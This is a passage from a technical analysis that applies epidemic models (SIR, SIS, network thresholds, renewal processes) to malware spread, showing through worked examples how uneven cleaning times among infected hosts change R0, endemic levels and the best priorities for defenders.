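Early in an outbreak, defenders may know the growth rate but not β. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, show that the growth rate alone does not determine R0. The answer depends on the distribution of generation intervals, the times between a host's own infection and the infections it causes. For a constant removal rate they obtain R0 = 1 + r/γ. Without that assumption, but still with constant infectiousness, the growth equation gives:

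R0 = rE[T]/(1 − E[e^(−rT)])

Suppose defenders see the malware in the 90/10 example growing at 0.076 per day. If they know the mean removal time of 10.9 days but assume a constant removal rate, they calculate an R0 of 1.83. If they use the average removal rate of 0.901 per day instead, they get 1.08 and may think that cleaning every host 10% faster would stop the outbreak. Even with that faster cleaning, the true R0 would be about 5.

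Dividing daily removals by the number of infected hosts does not solve the problem while the outbreak is growing. At this growth rate, fast hosts make up 42% of current infections and the average removal rate is 0.42 per day, which suggests a mean removal time of 2.4 days and an R0 of 1.18.

Wallinga and Lipsitch also show that more variation in generation intervals makes an epidemic grow faster for a given R0 and mean interval. This is consistent with the slower growth in the 90/10 example, because the mean interval is longer there. With constant infectiousness, the mean generation interval is E[T²]/(2E[T]). It is 10.9 days for a constant removal rate and 92 days in the 90/10 example, because slow hosts cause many of their infections months after being infected.

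For growing epidemics, Wallinga and Lipsitch derive an upper limit on R0 of e^(rG), where r is the growth rate and G is the mean generation interval. The limit is useful for influenza, where generation intervals average about three days and vary little. With a growth rate of 0.20 per day, R0 could be at most 1.77, and their estimate from observed intervals was 1.73. The limit also holds in the 90/10 example, but there it is above 1,000, which is too high to be useful.

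The assumptions can matter a lot even for a disease with much less variation. Britton and Lindenstrand estimated a growth rate of 0.053 per day from data on the 2003 SARS outbreak in China. Their estimate of R0 ranged from 1.29 to 2.51, depending on the assumed lengths and variability of the latent period (the delay before a patient becomes infectious) and the infectious period. Most of this range came from the mean lengths. Changing only the variability of the infectious period moved the estimate by at most 6%, but they considered standard deviations no larger than 4/7 of the mean, compared with four times the mean in the 90/10 example.

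### When the mean removal time is infinite

One heavy-tailed curve with an infinite mean is S(t) = (1 + t)^(−0.8), with t in days. Half of all infections end within 1.4 days, but 0.9% last more than a year and 0.14% more than ten years. The mean up to a cut-off of c days is:

∫₀ᶜ (1 + t)^(−0.8) dt = 5[(1 + c)^0.2 − 1]

The mean infectious period is 11.3 days with a cut-off of one year and 20.8 days with a cut-off of ten years, and it grows without limit as the cut-off increases. If β is 0.07 per day, R0 is 0.79 with the first cut-off and 1.46 with the second. R0 reaches 1 at a cut-off of about two years and four months. The threshold therefore depends on very few infections, which most studies are too short to observe.

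If this curve comes from hosts whose constant rates follow a gamma distribution, the average rate is 0.8 per day. A modeller who used that average would calculate a mean removal time of 1.25 days and an R0 of 0.09.

If infections could last forever, R0 would be infinite and there would be no threshold. *Critical time-dependent branching process modelling epidemic spreading with containment measures* (2022) reaches this conclusion for a model in which the infectious period follows a power law. When the exponent of the period's probability density is between 1 and 2, the infection can spread at any infectivity above zero. The density in the example above has an exponent of 1.8.

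Even when R0 is infinite, the growth rate remains finite and can be low. For β = 0.07, the growth equation gives a doubling time of about two and a half years, and a single introduction has only a 1.1% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. The extra infections that make R0 infinite occur so late that they have almost no effect on the first few years.

Angstmann, Henry and McGann (2015), in *A fractional order recovery SIR model from a stochastic process*, turn power-law recovery into differential equations. They assume that S(t) eventually falls as t^(−κ), with κ between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, without deaths and with all infections starting at or after time 0, the usual removal term γi becomes a constant μ times the fractional derivative of i of order 1 − κ. For the infections that begin after time 0, this derivative is:

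(1/Γ(κ)) d/dt ∫₀ᵗ i(u)/(t − u)^(1−κ) du

The integral includes the number of infected hosts at all earlier times, so the current removal rate depends on the history of the outbreak. The model becomes the ordinary SIR model when κ = 1. Angstmann and colleagues criticise earlier fractional models for replacing ordinary derivatives with fractional ones without deriving the change from how individuals recover.

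Their full model also includes deaths, which for computers correspond to machines being retired. If machines leave service at a constant rate δ, an infection is still present at age t with probability e^(−δt)S(t). The mean time until removal or retirement is then finite, and the condition that Angstmann and colleagues derive for a lasting infection is equivalent to R0 > 1, where:

R0 = β/(δ + μδ^(1−κ))

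As δ approaches zero, R0 grows without limit for any κ below 1. In their numerical example, with β = 2, δ = 0.001 and μ = 1 per unit of time, R0 is 2.0 for κ = 1, 4.0 for κ = 0.9 and 61 for κ = 0.5.

Machines are eventually retired, so the mean infection time is not really infinite, but R0 then depends on how long machines stay in use. For S(t) = (1 + t)^(−0.8), the average infection lasts 15.6 days if machines stay in service for a mean of five years after infection, and 18.7 days if they stay for ten. At β = 0.07, the malware can persist in both cases. If the mean were one year, the average infection would last 10.0 days and the malware would die out. For malware with a very heavy tail, records of hardware replacement may therefore be as important as records of cleaning.

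### Which removals to speed up

Because R0 depends on the mean, speeding up removal in one group of hosts lowers R0 in proportion to that group's share of the total time infected. In the 90/10 example, fast hosts account for 90% of infections but only 8% of the total time infected. Halving their mean removal time lowers R0 from 5.45 to 5.2, and even cleaning them instantly would lower it only to 5. Halving the slow hosts' mean removal time lowers R0 to 2.95.

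To reach the threshold by speeding up the slow group alone, defenders would have to reduce its mean removal time from 100 days to 11. They could also impose a limit on every infection, for example by quarantining any host that is still infected at a certain age. With a limit of c days, R0 is:

0.5 × [0.9(1 − e^(−c)) + 10(1 − e^(−0.01c))]

This equals 1 when c is about 11.6 days. Only 9% of infections last that long, so the provider would have to quarantine fairly few customers.

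| Change to removal | R0 | Growth rate per day | One introduction dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 0.076 | 85% |
| Halve the fast hosts' removal time | 5.2 | 0.054 | 89% |
| Halve the slow hosts' removal time | 2.95 | 0.066 | 87% |
| End every infection by about day 11.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the fast hosts' removal time lowers R0 less than halving the slow hosts' does, but it slows the early outbreak more. It raises the doubling time from 9 days to 13, compared with 10 for the slow hosts. Early growth depends heavily on the infections a fast host would cause in its first day or two, whereas many of a slow host's infections would come months later. Faster routine cleaning can therefore allow more time for a patch, but it cannot bring this malware below the threshold on its own.

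The limit of 11.6 days works only if it runs from the moment of infection and applies to every host. If defenders first notice each infection five days after it begins and start counting then, R0 is 1.2. If they count from the moment of infection but cannot reach one in ten of the slow hosts, R0 is 1.4, even though those unreachable hosts account for only 1% of all new infections.

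## Calculating the threshold on a network

When any host can infect any other, a host that stays infected keeps finding new victims, and R0 depends only on the mean removal time. Real malware often reaches only a limited set of neighbours, such as the other machines in an office. In the SIR model, where a cleaned host becomes immune, an infected host can infect each neighbour only once. After it has infected most of them, staying infected for longer causes almost no new infections. In the SIS model, neighbours can catch the malware again, so the extra time matters more.

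### The chance of infecting one neighbour

From here on, β is the rate at which an infected host infects each susceptible neighbour, not its total infection rate. If β is 0.05 per day, a host that stays infected for one day infects a given neighbour with probability 4.9%. If it stays infected for 100 days, the probability is 99.3%, and another 900 days would add less than one percentage point.

The per-edge transmissibility P is the probability that an infected host infects a given neighbour before its own infection ends. (An edge is a connection between two hosts.) Let f(t) be the probability density of the time the host would need to infect the neighbour if nobody cleaned it. Taitelbaum and Assaf then define the transmissibility as:

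P = ∫₀^∞ f(t) S(t) dt

For each age t, this multiplies the chance that transmission would happen at that age by the chance that the infection lasts that long. With constant infectiousness, f(t) = βe^(−βt). A host that stays infected for a time T then fails to infect the neighbour with probability e^(−βT), so averaging over removal times gives:

P = β ∫₀^∞ e^(−βt) S(t) dt = 1 − E[e^(−βT)]

The factor e^(−βt) is the chance that this host has not infected the neighbour by age t, and it gives later ages less weight. Without it, the integral would be βE[T], the mean number of infection attempts on that neighbour. If β is so low that even the longest infections rarely spread to a given neighbour, P is close to βE[T] and the mean of T is again enough.

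Since 1 − e^(−βT) levels off as T grows, a very long infection raises P by less than several short ones lower it. For a given mean removal time, P is therefore highest when all infections last equally long, and it falls as removal times become more variable.

### How much the variation matters

Taitelbaum and Assaf calculate P for gamma-distributed times. Here the gamma distribution describes the removal times themselves, not the hosts' removal rates as in the earlier power-law example. Let the mean infection time be 1/β, the mean removal time 1/γ, and the two shape parameters a and α. Then:

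P = I_z(a, α), where z = aβ/(aβ + αγ)

I_z is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software can calculate. For constant infectiousness, a = 1 and the formula simplifies to:

P = 1 − [αγ/(αγ + β)]^α

The standard deviation of the removal times is 1/√α times their mean, and the removal rate is constant when α = 1. If the mean infection and removal times are equal, P is 0.50 at α = 1 and 1 − (0.1/1.1)^0.1 = 0.21 at α = 0.1.

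| Shape α of the removal times | Standard deviation divided by mean | P when β = γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 1 (constant rate) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| All infections equally long | 0 | 0.63 |

Taitelbaum and Assaf accordingly find that removal times have a sizeable effect only when α is far below 1. They report similar trends for Weibull and lognormal times. More variable infection times have the opposite effect, because they make very early transmission more likely. If the removal rate were constant and the infection times had a shape of 0.1 instead, P would be 0.79.

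Their simulations support the formula but do not test its prediction that sufficiently uneven removal can bring malware below the outbreak threshold. For uneven removal, they simulated networks of 3,000 hosts with ten neighbours each and α values of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0. The distributions of outbreak sizes matched the theory, but P varied only from 0.155 to 0.164. An outbreak on this network needs a P above 1/9, or 0.111, because each newly infected host has nine neighbours left to infect. At α = 0.1 and the same mean, the formula gives a P of 0.100, so the same malware would fall below the threshold.

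### Fast and slow hosts on a random network

Suppose the hosts in the 90/10 example, with removal rates of 1 and 0.01 per day, form a random network in which every pair is equally likely to be connected and the average host has ten neighbours. With β = 0.05 per neighbour per day, the average host's total rate is still 0.5 per day.

A host with removal rate γ infects a given neighbour with probability β/(β + γ). This is 0.048 for a fast host and 0.83 for a slow one, so:

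P = 0.9 × 0.048 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.126

Taitelbaum and Assaf show that the reproduction number R0 on such a network is the mean number of neighbours times P. A newly infected host has one fewer neighbour to infect, because one of them infected it, but well-connected hosts are more likely to catch the malware, and on this kind of network the two effects cancel. The reproduction number is therefore 1.26, compared with 5.45 when any host can infect any other. A slow host infects 8.3 others on average instead of 50.

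The two simple ways of choosing a single removal rate both give the wrong reproduction number, one too low and the other too high. The average removal rate of 0.901 per day gives 0.53, which wrongly implies that the malware will die out. A constant rate that matches the true mean removal time of 10.9 days gives 3.53, almost three times the correct value.

For any mixture of hosts with constant removal rates, the true P lies between the value calculated from the average removal rate and the value calculated from the average removal time. Using the average rate gives too low a P because β/(β + γ) curves upwards as a function of γ. Using the average time gives too high a P because the same probability, written in terms of a host's mean removal time m = 1/γ, is βm/(1 + βm), which curves downwards.

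The table keeps the total infection rate at 0.5 per day but divides it among different numbers of neighbours.

| Average number of neighbours | Using the average removal rate | Using a constant rate with the true mean | True reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.61 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 3.53 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 5.17 | 3.78 |
| No limit | 0.55 | 5.45 | 5.45 |

With five neighbours per host, the malware cannot sustain itself. With a constant removal rate, the mean removal time that reproduces the true P is P/[β(1 − P)]. This increases with the number of neighbours, from 2.1 days with five to 2.9 with ten and 7.9 with 100, so a modeller cannot choose a replacement for 1/γ from removal times alone.

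The choice also affects how far an outbreak spreads. On this network, the share ρ of hosts that a large SIR outbreak eventually infects satisfies ρ = 1 − e^(−10Pρ). This gives 38% for the true mixture and 97% for the constant rate with the same mean. *Pairwise approximation for SIR type network epidemics with non-Markovian recovery* (Röst, Vizi and Kiss, 2016) proves a final-size formula for network models with arbitrary removal times, including fixed, uniform and gamma-distributed ones.

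P alone does not determine whether a single introduction takes off. If each connection transmitted independently with probability P, one introduction would start a large outbreak with probability 38%. But a host's connections share the same removal time, so a slow host infects most of its neighbours while a fast one usually infects none. The probability q of dying out then satisfies:

q = E[e^(−10(1−q)(1−e^(−βT)))]

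The smaller solution is 0.92, which leaves only an 8% chance of a large outbreak.

### Faster cleaning and very long infections

Limited contacts can reverse the priorities for cleaning. On the random network with ten neighbours per host, halving the fast hosts' mean removal time is more effective than halving the slow hosts'.

| Change to removal | R0 if any host can infect any other | Reproduction number with ten neighbours |
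|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 1.26 |
| Halve the fast hosts' removal time | 5.2 | 1.05 |
| Halve the slow hosts' removal time | 2.95 | 1.14 |

Halving a slow host's mean removal time from 100 days to 50 reduces the share of neighbours it infects only from 83% to 71%. For a fast host, halving the removal time nearly halves the number of neighbours it infects. Defenders can still reach the threshold by cleaning only the slow hosts faster, which requires reducing their mean removal time from 100 days to 27, compared with 11 in the well-mixed case. A time limit on every infection reaches the threshold at 19 days, compared with 11.6 in the well-mixed case.

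The limit on contacts matters most when the mean removal time is infinite. On a network, P cannot exceed 1, so the reproduction number is finite even for the earlier curve S(t) = (1 + t)^(−0.8). Infections that last for decades no longer determine whether the malware spreads, because they run out of neighbours to infect. If a total rate of 0.07 per day is divided among ten neighbours, P is 0.052 and the reproduction number is 0.52. The malware would need a total rate of about 0.19 per day to reach the threshold.

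### When cleaned hosts can catch the malware again

The SIR calculation suits malware whose removal also closes the security hole. The SIS model is closer to Mirai, which can return after a restart.

Cator, van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times*, derive an SIS threshold for any distribution of removal times with a finite mean. Each time a host becomes infected, their model draws a new removal time from the same distribution. Let vᵢ be the share of time that host i spends infected once the epidemic has settled, and M the number of times an infected host tries to infect a given neighbour before it is cleaned.

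Over a long period L, neighbour j has vⱼL/E[T] separate infections, and in each it tries to infect host i an average of E[M] times. An attempt succeeds only if host i is susceptible. Cator and colleagues assume that this happens with probability 1 − vᵢ, whatever the state of the neighbour. This is a mean-field approximation, which replaces the actual state of the surrounding hosts with an average. The successful attempts must equal the number of times host i becomes infected, vᵢL/E[T]. The factor L/E[T] cancels, leaving:

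vᵢ = E[M] (1 − vᵢ) Σⱼ vⱼ

The sum is over the neighbours of host i. An infection can persist if E[M]λ₁ > 1, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. This matrix has a 1 for each pair of connected hosts and a 0 for every other pair. If every host has k neighbours, λ₁ = k.

If infection attempts occur at random times at a constant rate β, then E[M] = βE[T], whatever the shape of the removal-time distribution. In this approximation, the SIS threshold therefore depends only on the mean removal time. For the 90/10 distribution on a network where every host has ten neighbours, the threshold quantity is 0.05 × 10.9 × 10 = 5.45, the same as in a well-mixed population. Under SIR, the reproduction number on that network is 9 × 0.126 = 1.14.

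Tomovski, Basnarkov and Abazi (2021) extend the condition to hosts that are not infectious throughout their infection. If B(t) is the probability that a host is infectious at age t, given that it is still infected, their model's infection dies out when:

βλ₁ ∫₀^∞ B(t) S(t) dt < 1

With constant infectiousness, B(t) is 1 and the integral is the mean removal time. If a provider quarantines hosts a certain time after infection, B(t) is zero from then on, and any later time they spend infected adds nothing to the integral.

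### Where the mean-field approximation fails

Some attempts are wasted under SIS too, because they hit neighbours that are still infected. If a host has ten initially healthy neighbours that only it can infect, and all removal times are drawn from the 90/10 distribution, it causes an average of 4.3 successful infections before it is cleaned. The mean-field formula instead uses the average number of attempts, which is 5.45. It therefore overestimates spread, and the threshold it gives for β is a lower bound.

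Starnini, Gleeson and Boguñá (2017), in *Equivalence between non-Markovian and Markovian dynamics in epidemic spreading processes*, explain why the shape of the removal-time distribution can still matter. In a settled epidemic, a host's removal rate, averaged over all the times it is infected, is exactly 1/E[T]. But the state of a host's neighbours is related to how long the host has been infected. For example, an infected neighbour with no other connections must have caught the malware from this host, so the host's infection is older. If the removal rate depends on the infection's age, it therefore also depends on the state of the neighbours, and no single constant rate can replace it.

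Starnini and colleagues therefore restrict their main result to constant removal rates. They show that an SIS epidemic with irregularly timed infection attempts then settles at the same level of infection as one with a suitable constant infection rate. Their simulations confirm this on lattices (regular grids) and several kinds of random network. The result does not justify replacing uneven removal times with their mean.

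Simulations suggest that the error is often small. Boguñá, Lafuerza and colleagues (2013), in *Simulating non-Markovian stochastic processes*, found that uneven removal made at most a minor difference to SIS epidemics on random networks, and only when removal times varied greatly. Cator and colleagues found that their approximation agreed well with simulations on complete and random networks of 500 hosts, but less well on a lattice. In most of these tests, they varied the infection times and kept the removal rate constant. They varied both only on the complete network, where every host is connected to every other.

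*Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on networks* (2009) examines infections that all last equally long and finds that the mean-field approximation can be off by up to 10%. *The Accuracy of Mean-Field Approximation for Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Spreading* (2016) finds that accuracy depends mainly on the share of hosts infected and is best when that share is high. The approximation is therefore less reliable near the threshold, where few hosts are infected.

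Zhou's 2019 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *SIS Epidemics on Network with Non-Markovian Curing Process*, tested the most extreme removal times. Its simulations used Weibull distributions with the same mean but different shapes, and the results were consistent with the mean-field threshold for shapes between 0.2 and 10. This appears to be strong support for the threshold, because at a shape of 0.2 the standard deviation is almost 16 times the mean.

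However, each run lasted only 50 times the mean removal time. At a shape of 0.2, about a third of the mean comes from the time infections persist beyond that point, so the runs were too short to show the full effect of these long infections.

The sharp threshold disappeared when the shape parameter was below 0.2. Zhou started each run with every host infected, and many runs ended almost at once because most infections were extremely short. In other runs, a few very long infections kept the malware going at low infection rates. Runs that continued past the start settled at about the same infection level as runs with a constant removal rate, so much of the difference came from early extinction.

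The distribution of recovery times can affect the course of an epidemic even where the threshold depends only on the mean recovery time. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *SIS Epidemic Modelling on Homogeneous Networked System* that this distribution significantly affects the dynamics of their mean-field SIS model.

### When cleaning follows the host's own schedule

The timing of some removals does not depend on when the infection began. If a router restarts every Sunday, Mirai disappears on Sunday whether it arrived that morning or on Monday. Mathematicians study this with the renewal contact process, in which each host has its own sequence of cure times, separated by random gaps. A cure has no effect if the host is healthy at the time.

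*Contact process under renewals I* (2018) proves that on an infinite lattice the threshold is zero if the gaps have a sufficiently heavy tail, so an infection has some chance of surviving forever at any infection rate above zero. *Renewal Contact Processes* (Fontes, Mountford and colleagues, 2021) shows that the threshold is above zero under a condition only slightly stronger than a finite mean gap. *Improved Survival Results for the One-Dimensional Renewal Contact Process* (2026) shows that for hosts in a line, an infection can survive at a high enough infection rate whenever no single gap length has positive probability.

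With infinite mean gaps, even a handful of hosts can be enough. Fontes, Gomes and Sanchis (2019), in *Contact Process under heavy-tailed renewals on finite graphs*, consider gaps whose survival function falls roughly as t^(−κ), with κ between 0.5 and 1. At every infection rate, the infection can survive for ever if the number of connected hosts is greater than 1/(1 − κ). It always dies out if the number is below:

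2 + (2κ − 1)/[(1 − κ)(2 − κ)]

For κ = 0.8, these limits are 5 and 4.5. Six hosts can therefore sustain the malware indefinitely, but four cannot, however infectious it is. The theorem does not determine whether five can.

Real machines eventually leave service, but the result shows how a few devices that are restarted irregularly could keep an infection going by passing it to one another during long gaps between restarts.

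### Slow removal at well-connected hosts

If removal is slow on particular hosts, instead of varying at random between infections, those hosts' position in the network matters. *In-homogeneous Virus Spread in Networks* (2013) extends the SIS mean-field model to hosts with different infection and curing rates. A simple example is a star network, in which one hub is connected to ten leaves that have no other neighbours.

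An infected hub tries to infect each leaf an average of β/γ_hub times, and each infected leaf tries to infect the hub β/γ_leaf times. Multiplying these and adding up over the leaves gives the number of new hub infections that one hub infection causes after two steps. The threshold quantity is the square root, which gives the growth per step:

β √[(1/γ_hub) Σ (1/γ_leaf)]

Suppose β is 0.1 per day and the normal removal rate is 1 per day. A slow host has a rate of 0.01.

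| Slow host | Mean removal time across the 11 hosts | Threshold quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 0.32 |
| One leaf | 10 days | 1.04 |
| The hub | 10 days | 3.16 |

One slow leaf is just enough to bring the star above the mean-field threshold, while a slow hub brings it far above. The mean removal time across the hosts is the same in both cases, but the slow hub attacks ten hosts during its 100 days and the slow leaf attacks only one.

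These figures are approximate. Cator and Van Mieghem (2013) show that for large stars with equal removal rates, the true threshold is higher than the mean-field value by a factor that grows slowly with the number of hosts. A value of 1.04 is therefore weak evidence that the infection would last a long time. The infection eventually dies out by chance on any finite star with these removal rates.

A large hub can keep an infection going for a very long time because the hub and its neighbours repeatedly reinfect each other. *Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (2026) describes how this local reinfection can sustain an SIS epidemic in networks where large hubs are rare and far apart.

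Under SIR, a slow leaf infects the hub with probability 91% but can infect no other node. A slow hub infects 9.1 leaves on average, compared with 0.9 for a hub with the normal removal rate.

The same effect appears in larger networks. If hosts connect at random apart from their different numbers of neighbours k, the SIR reproduction number is:

E[k(k − 1)P]/E[k]

Here P is the transmissibility of each host, and the averages are over all hosts. Suppose 90% of hosts have five neighbours and 10% have 55, so the average is again ten. With β = 0.05 and 10% of hosts slow, as before, the reproduction number is 4.0 if the slow hosts are chosen at random. It is 1.7 if they all have five neighbours, and 24.8 if they all have 55.

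A survey of how long each host takes to be cleaned would give the same distribution in all three cases. Infection records would differ, because well-connected hosts account for 55% of new infections early in an outbreak, but these records do not show how many others each host can infect. Defenders therefore need to know which hosts are both slow to be cleaned and able to reach many others. They cannot learn this from the peer lists of Mozi's long-lived central nodes.

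## Calculating the endemic level and the time until the last infection ends

In a well-mixed SIS population, the mean removal time is enough to calculate R0 but not always the endemic level. Suppose malware spreads at β = 0.5 per day through two large, well-mixed populations. In both, 90% of the first infections have a removal rate of 1 per day and 10% have a rate of 0.01 per day, so R0 is 5.45. In the first population, all hosts are alike, and each infection is randomly fast or slow to be removed. In the second, removal is always slow in a tenth of the hosts and always fast in the rest. The malware settles at 82% of hosts in the first population and 15% in the second.

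Identical hosts whose removal rate falls with the age of the infection would also settle at 82%, because the lengths of infections follow the same distribution in every host. The cause of uneven removal therefore affects the endemic level but not R0, and it cannot be identified from data with only one duration per host.

### Deriving the two levels

Let i be the infected share. If each infection draws its duration afresh, βi(1 − i) new infections per host begin each day and last E[T] days on average. In a steady state, the infected share is the number that begin per day times the average time they last:

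i = βi(1 − i)E[T]

Dividing by i gives i = 1 − 1/R0, which is 82% for an R0 of 5.45.

If slowness belongs to the host, each healthy host catches the malware at a rate Λ = βi. A host with removal rate γ is healthy for 1/Λ days on average and then infected for 1/γ days, so it spends a share Λ/(Λ + γ) of its time infected. Averaging over fast and slow hosts gives:

i = 0.9Λ/(Λ + 1) + 0.1Λ/(Λ + 0.01)

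Since i = Λ/β = 2Λ, dividing by Λ leaves:

2 = 0.9/(Λ + 1) + 0.1/(Λ + 0.01)

This simplifies to 2Λ² + 1.02Λ − 0.089 = 0. The positive solution is Λ = 0.076 per day, so i is 15%.

| In the endemic state | Fast hosts | Slow hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all hosts | 90% | 10% |
| Infected on a given day | 7% | 88% |
| Share of infected hosts | 42% | 58% |
| Share of new infections | 98.6% | 1.4% |
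| Infections per host per year | 26 | 3.2 |

In the endemic state, most slow hosts are already infected, so nearly all new infections are in fast hosts and end within a few days. The average new infection lasts 2.4 days, compared with 10.9 when the malware first arrived. Cleaning every host 20% faster would lower the endemic level only from 15% to 13%. However, a modeller who measured new infections in this state would calculate an R0 of 1.18 and might expect the faster cleaning to eliminate the malware.

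For a given R0, fixed differences in removal rates between hosts cannot raise the endemic level above 1 − 1/R0. A host with mean removal time m spends a share Λm/(1 + Λm) of its time infected. This share is a concave function of m, so its average over hosts is at most its value at the average m.

The endemic level of 15% equals the probability, calculated earlier, that a single introduction starts a lasting outbreak. Wilkinson and Sharkey (2013), in *An Exact Relationship Between Invasion Probability and Endemic Prevalence*, prove that the two are equal if each host has its own constant removal rate and every connection transmits equally well in both directions. Their proof reverses time, since under these conditions a chain of infections from one host to another is as likely as a chain in the opposite direction. The equality also holds for each host, so a slow host is infected 88% of the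 time and starts a lasting outbreak with probability 88%. It does not hold when durations are drawn afresh for each infection. In that case, only 15% of introductions start a lasting outbreak, but the malware settles at an endemic level of 82%.

Slow hosts can also explain endemic levels as low as about one machine in 1,000, the level of computer viruses in the 1990s, without requiring R0 to be almost exactly 1. Suppose β is 0.5 per day, one host in 1,000 stays infected for an average of 2,000 days, and all others are cleaned at a rate of 1 per day. R0 is then 1.5 and the endemic level is 0.1%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed scale-free networks as the explanation instead, and no removal times from that period exist to test whether slow hosts were the cause.

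### Simulations with freshly drawn durations

Tang and colleagues assume that the length of each infection is independent of the lengths of the host's earlier infections. For networks in which every host has k neighbours, they derive an endemic level of 1 − 1/(βkE[T]), where β is the infection rate per neighbour and E[T] is the mean removal time. Again, the mean is the only feature of the removal-time distribution that affects the endemic level.

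Tang and colleagues tested the formula on networks of 2,500 hosts, starting with 30% of hosts newly infected and averaging 50 runs. With ten neighbours per host, the formula predicted endemic levels of 80.8% for a constant removal rate, 81.6% for lognormal removal times and 77.8% for power-law times. The simulations settled close to these values. With power-law times, the infected share first oscillated around the predicted level, which they attribute to long-lasting infections.

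A more likely explanation seems to be that all the initial infections began together and every power-law infection lasted at least one unit of time, so none could end before time 1 and many ended soon afterwards. The power-law times also varied less than exponential ones, with a standard deviation of 0.58 times the mean, compared with 1.3 for the lognormal times and 4 in the 90/10 example. The simulations therefore support the formula for moderate variation but do not test it for very uneven removal.

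Sustained infection also required a higher infection rate than the formula predicted, especially on networks where nodes have few neighbours. Tang and colleagues attribute this to chance extinction near the threshold, but part of the reason is probably that their mean-field formula puts the threshold too low. For a constant removal rate of 1, *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) treats neighbours in pairs, which raises the threshold from 1/k to 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. The increase is 33% for four neighbours and 11% for ten.

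### Slow hosts as a core group

Epidemiologists have studied a similar concentration of infection in gonorrhoea, which leaves people susceptible after treatment. Hethcote and Yorke (1984), in *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population with a Core Group*, estimated that fewer than 1% of the 20 million Americans at risk had the disease at any given time. Almost no infectious contacts would then be with people who already had it, so such contacts could not limit its spread in the population as a whole. They concluded that these contacts must limit the spread within a smaller group, the core, where at least 20% were infected.

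In the model, the core is 2% of the population, and its members find new partners ten times as often as others. At equilibrium, 28% of the core and 3.8% of everyone else are infected, and the core causes 60% of all infections. If all core members became immune, the disease would die out.

Slow hosts play the same role in the 90/10 example. They cause 58% of infections, and R0 would be 0.45 without them. Hethcote and Yorke, however, gave everyone the same average duration of infection, 25 days, and defined the core by its number of contacts. Their more detailed model, in *Modeling Gonorrhea in a Population Divided into Eight Groups*, also separates infections with symptoms from those without, which is a closer parallel to fast and slow hosts.

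This difference affects how to find the core. People with many partners catch gonorrhoea repeatedly, so in the model, retesting treated patients after several weeks prevented about four times as many cases per test as testing people at random. For malware with slow hosts, the same strategy would find the wrong machines, because fast hosts are infected eight times as often as slow ones. Scanning the whole network twice would work better. In the 90/10 example, if the scans are ten days apart, 95% of the hosts found infected both times are slow.

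The best way to lower the endemic level also depends on whether slowness is fixed:

| Change to removal | Endemic level, durations drawn afresh | Endemic level, slow hosts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 15% |
| Halve the removal time of fast hosts or infections | 81% | 11% |
| Halve the removal time of slow hosts or infections | 66% | 13% |

When the same hosts are always slow to be cleaned, cleaning them twice as fast has little effect because they soon catch the malware again. Cleaning the other hosts faster reduces the endemic level more, but cannot eliminate the malware, since R0 remains 5.2. Closing the security hole on the slow hosts would eliminate it.

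### How long current infections will last

The residual lifetime is how much longer an infection found today will last. When removal times are uneven, the average residual lifetime is usually longer than the mean removal time, because long infections are overrepresented among those present on a given day. This effect is called length bias.

If new infections arrive at a steady rate, the chance of finding an infection of length T on a given day is proportional to T. The day is equally likely to fall anywhere within the infection, so on average T/2 remains. The mean residual lifetime is therefore:

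E[T × T/2]/E[T] = E[T²]/(2E[T])

The mean square of an exponential time is twice the square of its mean, so in the 90/10 example E[T²] is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,001.8. Dividing by 2 × 10.9 gives 92 days, more than eight times the mean removal time. By symmetry, the infections present today also began 92 days ago on average. Tang and colleagues derive the same expression for the average age, and their simulations agree with it except at extreme settings, where the malware often died out.

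The figure of 92 days applies when each infection draws a new duration. If the same hosts are always slow, they make up 58% of infected hosts, and the mean residual lifetime is 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 100, or about 59 days. The formula gives the same answer if its averages cover the infections that begin in the endemic state, only 1.4% of which are slow.

With a heavy tail, the mean residual lifetime can be infinite even if the mean removal time is finite. In the earlier office example, S(t) = (1 + t/10)⁻² has a mean of 10 days. After a long period of steady arrivals, the share of current infections that will last at least another t days is:

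(1/10) ∫ₜ^∞ (1 + u/10)⁻² du = (1 + t/10)⁻¹

Half of current infections end within ten days, but a tenth continue for at least 90 days, and the mean remaining lifetime is infinite. An average from a short study would therefore be a poor guide to how long the infections still active at its end will last.

### The decline after transmission stops

Suppose a new firewall rule suddenly stops all transmission but cleans no machines. From the fixed-host endemic state, the share of infections still present after t days is:

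0.42e^(−t) + 0.58e^(−0.01t)

Most of the fast hosts are clean within three days. After that, the total falls by about 1% a day. The table compares this with other starting points.

| Infections at the start | Left after 30 days | Left after 100 days | Left after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endemic state, slow hosts fixed | 43% | 21% | 1.5% |
| Endemic state, durations drawn afresh | 68% | 34% | 2.4% |
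| New infections that all begin on day 0 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 0.26% |
| Constant rate with the same mean of 10.9 days | 6.4% | 0.01% | practically none |

A survival curve from newly infected hosts would predict that 7.4% of infections remain after a month, but the true figure is 43% or 68% because of length bias.

The time until the last infection ends depends even more on the slow hosts. If n infections each have removal rate γ, the first removal takes 1/(nγ) days on average, the next takes 1/[(n − 1)γ], and so on until the last takes 1/γ. The expected total is:

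(1/γ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ≈ (ln n + 0.577)/γ

Among a million hosts in the fixed-host endemic state, about 152,000 are infected, of which 88,000 are slow. The fast infections end long before the last slow one, which ends after an average of (ln 88,000 + 0.577)/0.01, or about 1,200 days. There is a one-in-twenty chance that it takes more than 1,430 days.

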